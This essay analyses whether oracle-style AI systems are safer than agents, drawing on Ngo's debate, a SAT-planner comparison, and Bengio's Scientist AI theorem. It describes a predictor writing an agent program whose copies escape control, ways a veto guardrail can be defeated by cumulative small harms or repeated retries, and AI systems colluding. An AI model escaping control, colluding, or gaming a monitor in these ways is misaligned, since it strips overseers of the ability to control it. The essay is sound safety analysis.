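The argument has the same structure in each case. Ngo thought it clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to concede that it worked for the galaxy. Whether the argument works must therefore depend on something about the task, and the dialogue does not establish whether it works for curing cancer.

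Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI that can do each task would be. A very powerful agent would be dangerous with almost any task, so pointing out its danger does little to answer that question. Evolution selected people strongly for agency and hardly at all for abstract mathematics, so Ngo expected that machines could surpass people at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic.

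One commenter replied that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, whereas running a company involves dealing with customers and competitors. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half that level or ten times it. Another commenter argued that safety depends on the available actions. A chess program is safe because it can only choose chess moves, but a general AI asked for a plan to win at chess might propose injuring the opponent.

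The second reply fits the history of planning better. Solvers are faster and handle far larger formulas than they did in 1996, but they still return only values for the variables in the formula. Harder problems alone did not give them more actions to choose from. A very hard problem that allows only a narrow set of actions may therefore be safer than a moderately hard one that allows any action.

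Another commenter argued that an oracle's plan for a complicated task could not be complete. An experimenter's next step, for example, depends on the last result, and a plan that covered every possible result would be too large to write down. The oracle could report that it found no plan or ran out of time, which would make it useless. It could propose running some reasoning system that reacts to events, or it could ask for observations and give one instruction at a time. In the last two cases, people would still have to make sure that a system responding to the world in real time is safe, even if it is called an oracle.

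Size is a real problem, since a conditional plan for 20 roads that may each be open or closed has to cover more than a million cases. But the reasoning system that handles those cases can be a person. The three people who walked to the Boston subway could follow a one-sentence plan because they could work out the rest. An oracle that advises a hospital or laboratory can rely on the staff in the same way, as long as they understand the purpose of each step and events move slowly enough for them to respond.

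### When the answer is itself an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a hypothetical text predictor with no memory, no goals and no model of itself. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short program. The program would prompt the same predictor for a list of ideas, prompt it again to write code for each idea, and then run all the code.

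The predictor could write this program without wanting anything. A program that pursues a goal is an effective way to get paperclips, and the predictor gives effective answers. In the story, the user reads the program and declines to run it. The essay also describes what might happen if the user ran it: copies of the program improve one another until they escape control. That escalation is speculative, but the first step is not, because current coding agents routinely write and run programs.

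The truck planner can't return a plan that starts another planner, because "load" and "drive" don't do that. It could if someone added a "run this program" action and let the solver write the program.

### What the Riemann proof settles

Ngo's task C is now complete. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, places a tight limit on how irregularly prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found "working with Claude". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

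*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the discovery. Alpöge started in a simpler setting and steered towards one where two ideas might be combined. Claude contributed a crucial idea near the end of the argument.

The result supports Ngo's guess about task C. An AI system helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and people could check its answer without carrying out a plan or trusting the system's motives. The proof-checkers did the same job as the verified program that checks a SAT solver's claim that no satisfying assignment exists.

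Claude's success in finding a proof does not show that the task needs little agency. Claude also works as a coding agent, and we can tell little from a finished proof about how much planning went into finding it. Success with an isolated task also does not show where the danger begins in tasks involving companies, cures and governments.

The proof can also be checked without being understood, whereas Yudkowsky's examples tend to combine checking and understanding. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can still rely on the result, because the checkers need only the rules of logic and a correct statement of the theorem. Yates notes that experts have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one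 mathematicians mean. To check a plan for curing cancer, experts would likewise have to confirm that its goal was stated correctly, and they would also need an accurate description of human biology.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building an AI that only predicts, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to speed up research or to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

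In July 2026 the nonprofit LawZero released a formal version of the safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. Their target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial assumptions and updating them on a fixed set of data. The data distinguish established facts, such as measurements, from records of what people said. If a record states that an author claimed a drug works, the predictor has to estimate separately whether it does. The predictor therefore learns to explain what people write instead of imitating their goals.

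Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it may reward the predictor for forecasting future events as the ideal reasoner would, but never for what happens after someone releases its answers. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the likelihood of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

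Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the risk of that harm beyond an acceptable limit. They sort possible predictors into bands by how far each is from the ideal. Their theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. If C is instead a million, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

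The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. The team argues that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

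They acknowledge that the theorem does not assume independence, and the result changes completely without independence. Suppose one predictor in 100 tends to underrate slow emotional harm. That tendency alone could produce all 10,000 errors, so R could be near 1%. Training should reduce such a broad error, but the illustration doesn't show that it was rare to begin with. They also accept that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Tests could disprove a claimed value of R but not certify it.

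The theorem concerns the gap between the trained predictor and the ideal reasoner, much as the proofs about planners concern the correctness of the translation. If the data don't mention that the bridge is closed, even the ideal reasoner will predict that the truck arrives. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the ideal reasoner's predictions match the world, and they exclude misuse and honest mistakes.

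These arguments also depend on the guardrail working over a whole series of answers, even if the predictor is ideal. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the natural logarithm of the odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects add up. A guardrail that blocks only answers that raise it by more than 0.02 would release all of them, yet the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

### From predictor back to agent

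The guarantee does not stop anyone from building an agent around the predictor, and the 2025 proposal explains how to do it. Someone asks the predictor what action would achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports what happened and asks again. This is the replanning loop that turned the truck planner into something close to an agent. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero's own researchers are now working on agentic extensions.

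Readers of the 2025 proposal objected that it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. One pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its classifications as moves. A defender replied that training matters. In the defender's view, a system trained to raise a company's share price over several years will almost certainly become an agent, but one trained only on the accuracy of its answers probably won't, because its answers depend on what is true and not on what the user will do with them.

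That defence is convincing for a question such as "Is the bridge open?" but weaker for one such as "Which plan would deliver the package with the least fuel?" The user's second question asks for optimisation, so even an oracle designed only to give true answers has to find the best plan.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Google Maps is less passive than Karnofsky's description suggests. As Gwern points out, many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it is predicting. If the chance of a jam on the bridge road falls steadily from 90% when the forecast is 0%, to 10% when the forecast is 100%, then the only accurate forecast is 50%.

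Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. If a trusted system forecasts a 95% chance that a wholesaler short of money will go bankrupt, suppliers refuse it credit and the chance really is 95%. If the system forecasts 5%, they keep supplying the wholesaler and the chance is 5%. An oracle designed only for accuracy could give either forecast, but which one it gives may decide whether the business survives.

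The 2025 proposal is to predict what would happen if the AI did not exist or could not affect the rest of the world. This removes the oracle's choice, but the forecast may become false once people read it. One critic added that the method fails if AI systems collude.

Bengio and colleagues instead have the predictor estimate the consequences of releasing each possible forecast. If several would be accurate, separate software picks one by a rule that people have written and checked, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The software still selects an answer for its predicted consequences, but people can inspect the rule it uses.

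In some cases, a predictor could also meet the formal condition and still have a hidden preference. In the paper's toy example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecast influences its direction. The condition treats up and down as mirror images, so a predictor that meets it can steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, but can't steer it towards 5 from both sides.

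### What planners have and language models lack

Much of the reassurance that a SAT planner offers comes from restrictions that people impose before the search begins. A general language model answering in free text has none of them by default:

| Feature | SAT planner | General language model | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed actions | Can return only actions in the description | Can propose anything it can put into words or code | Accept only plans made from approved actions |
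| Fixed horizon | Covers a set number of steps | Has no set limit on steps | Limit the steps and ban actions that start open-ended processes |
| Readable description | People can inspect every precondition and effect | Holds most of its knowledge in the network's weights | Have the model write a description for people to check |
| Proof that no plan exists | Sometimes available, within the description | Failing to find a plan proves nothing | Send the written description to a solver |

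A list of actions helps only if each action is narrow. "Unload at B" allows one thing, but "send an email" or "run a command" allows almost anything, depending on the text. A horizon has a similar weakness, because a plan with the single step "hire a manager" is short, but the manager may work for years. The truck formula doesn't describe what happens after the last time step, so a solver can't take later harm into account.

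It is harder to restore a problem description that people can fully check. When a language model describes a planning problem in PDDL, people can read every line, but the model still determines what is left out. Bengio's predictor would answer some questions by stating its assumptions in ordinary language and giving a probability for each. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still contain beliefs that never appear in these statements.

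Proofs that no plan exists could be useful for safety as well as for planning. In the example where one of two vans must always stay at the depot, someone could ask the solver for a plan that leaves the depot empty. If a verified planner shows that none exists, no sequence of the listed actions can break the rule, even one nobody has thought of. The proof doesn't cover actions missing from the description, such as a driver leaving without permission.

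These restrictions also remove much of a language model's appeal, such as its ability to suggest a sensible action that nobody has listed.

### Useful plans and consequential plans

A more accurate description of the world makes a plan more likely to work. If the dispatcher enters the correct fuel consumption and the bridge closure, the truck is more likely to arrive, even if it is carrying stolen goods. For any plan that people intend to carry out, being useful is largely the same as being consequential, so the trade-off can be reduced in several ways but not eliminated.

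One approach is to improve the parts of the description that concern harm. Adding a penalty for breakages, for example, makes the truck's plans safer and more useful. But the benefit depends on the planner's objective. The same description of where the police are can help a planner keep out of their way during an emergency or escape from them after a robbery.

Another approach is to give the solver accurate information about the task but deliberately none about the people who supervise it. SATFC had detailed data on interference between television stations, but its formula contained nothing about the officials running the auction, so it could not select an answer for its effect on them. The drawback is clear from Boston, where a model of how families would react might have produced a better school timetable. But if the district had built such a model and asked for the timetable with the fewest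 complaints, the solver might have changed fewer schools' start times. If the announcement date was also a variable, it might have kept the same timetable and scheduled the announcement for the holidays.

Some problems, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, have valuable answers that require no description of the physical world. An oracle restricted to mathematical questions could do important work while returning only proofs, although people could still use the results to cause harm.

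A fourth way is to keep the most accurate model out of the search and use it only to veto plans. A limited planner proposes a delivery, and a predictor with much more information about the world estimates the risk. This works less well if the planner keeps trying until a plan passes. If the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, the chance that it approves at least one of 15 independent harmful proposals is about 14%. Stopping after the first rejection and calling a person avoids this accumulation, but may miss a good plan that the next attempt would have found.
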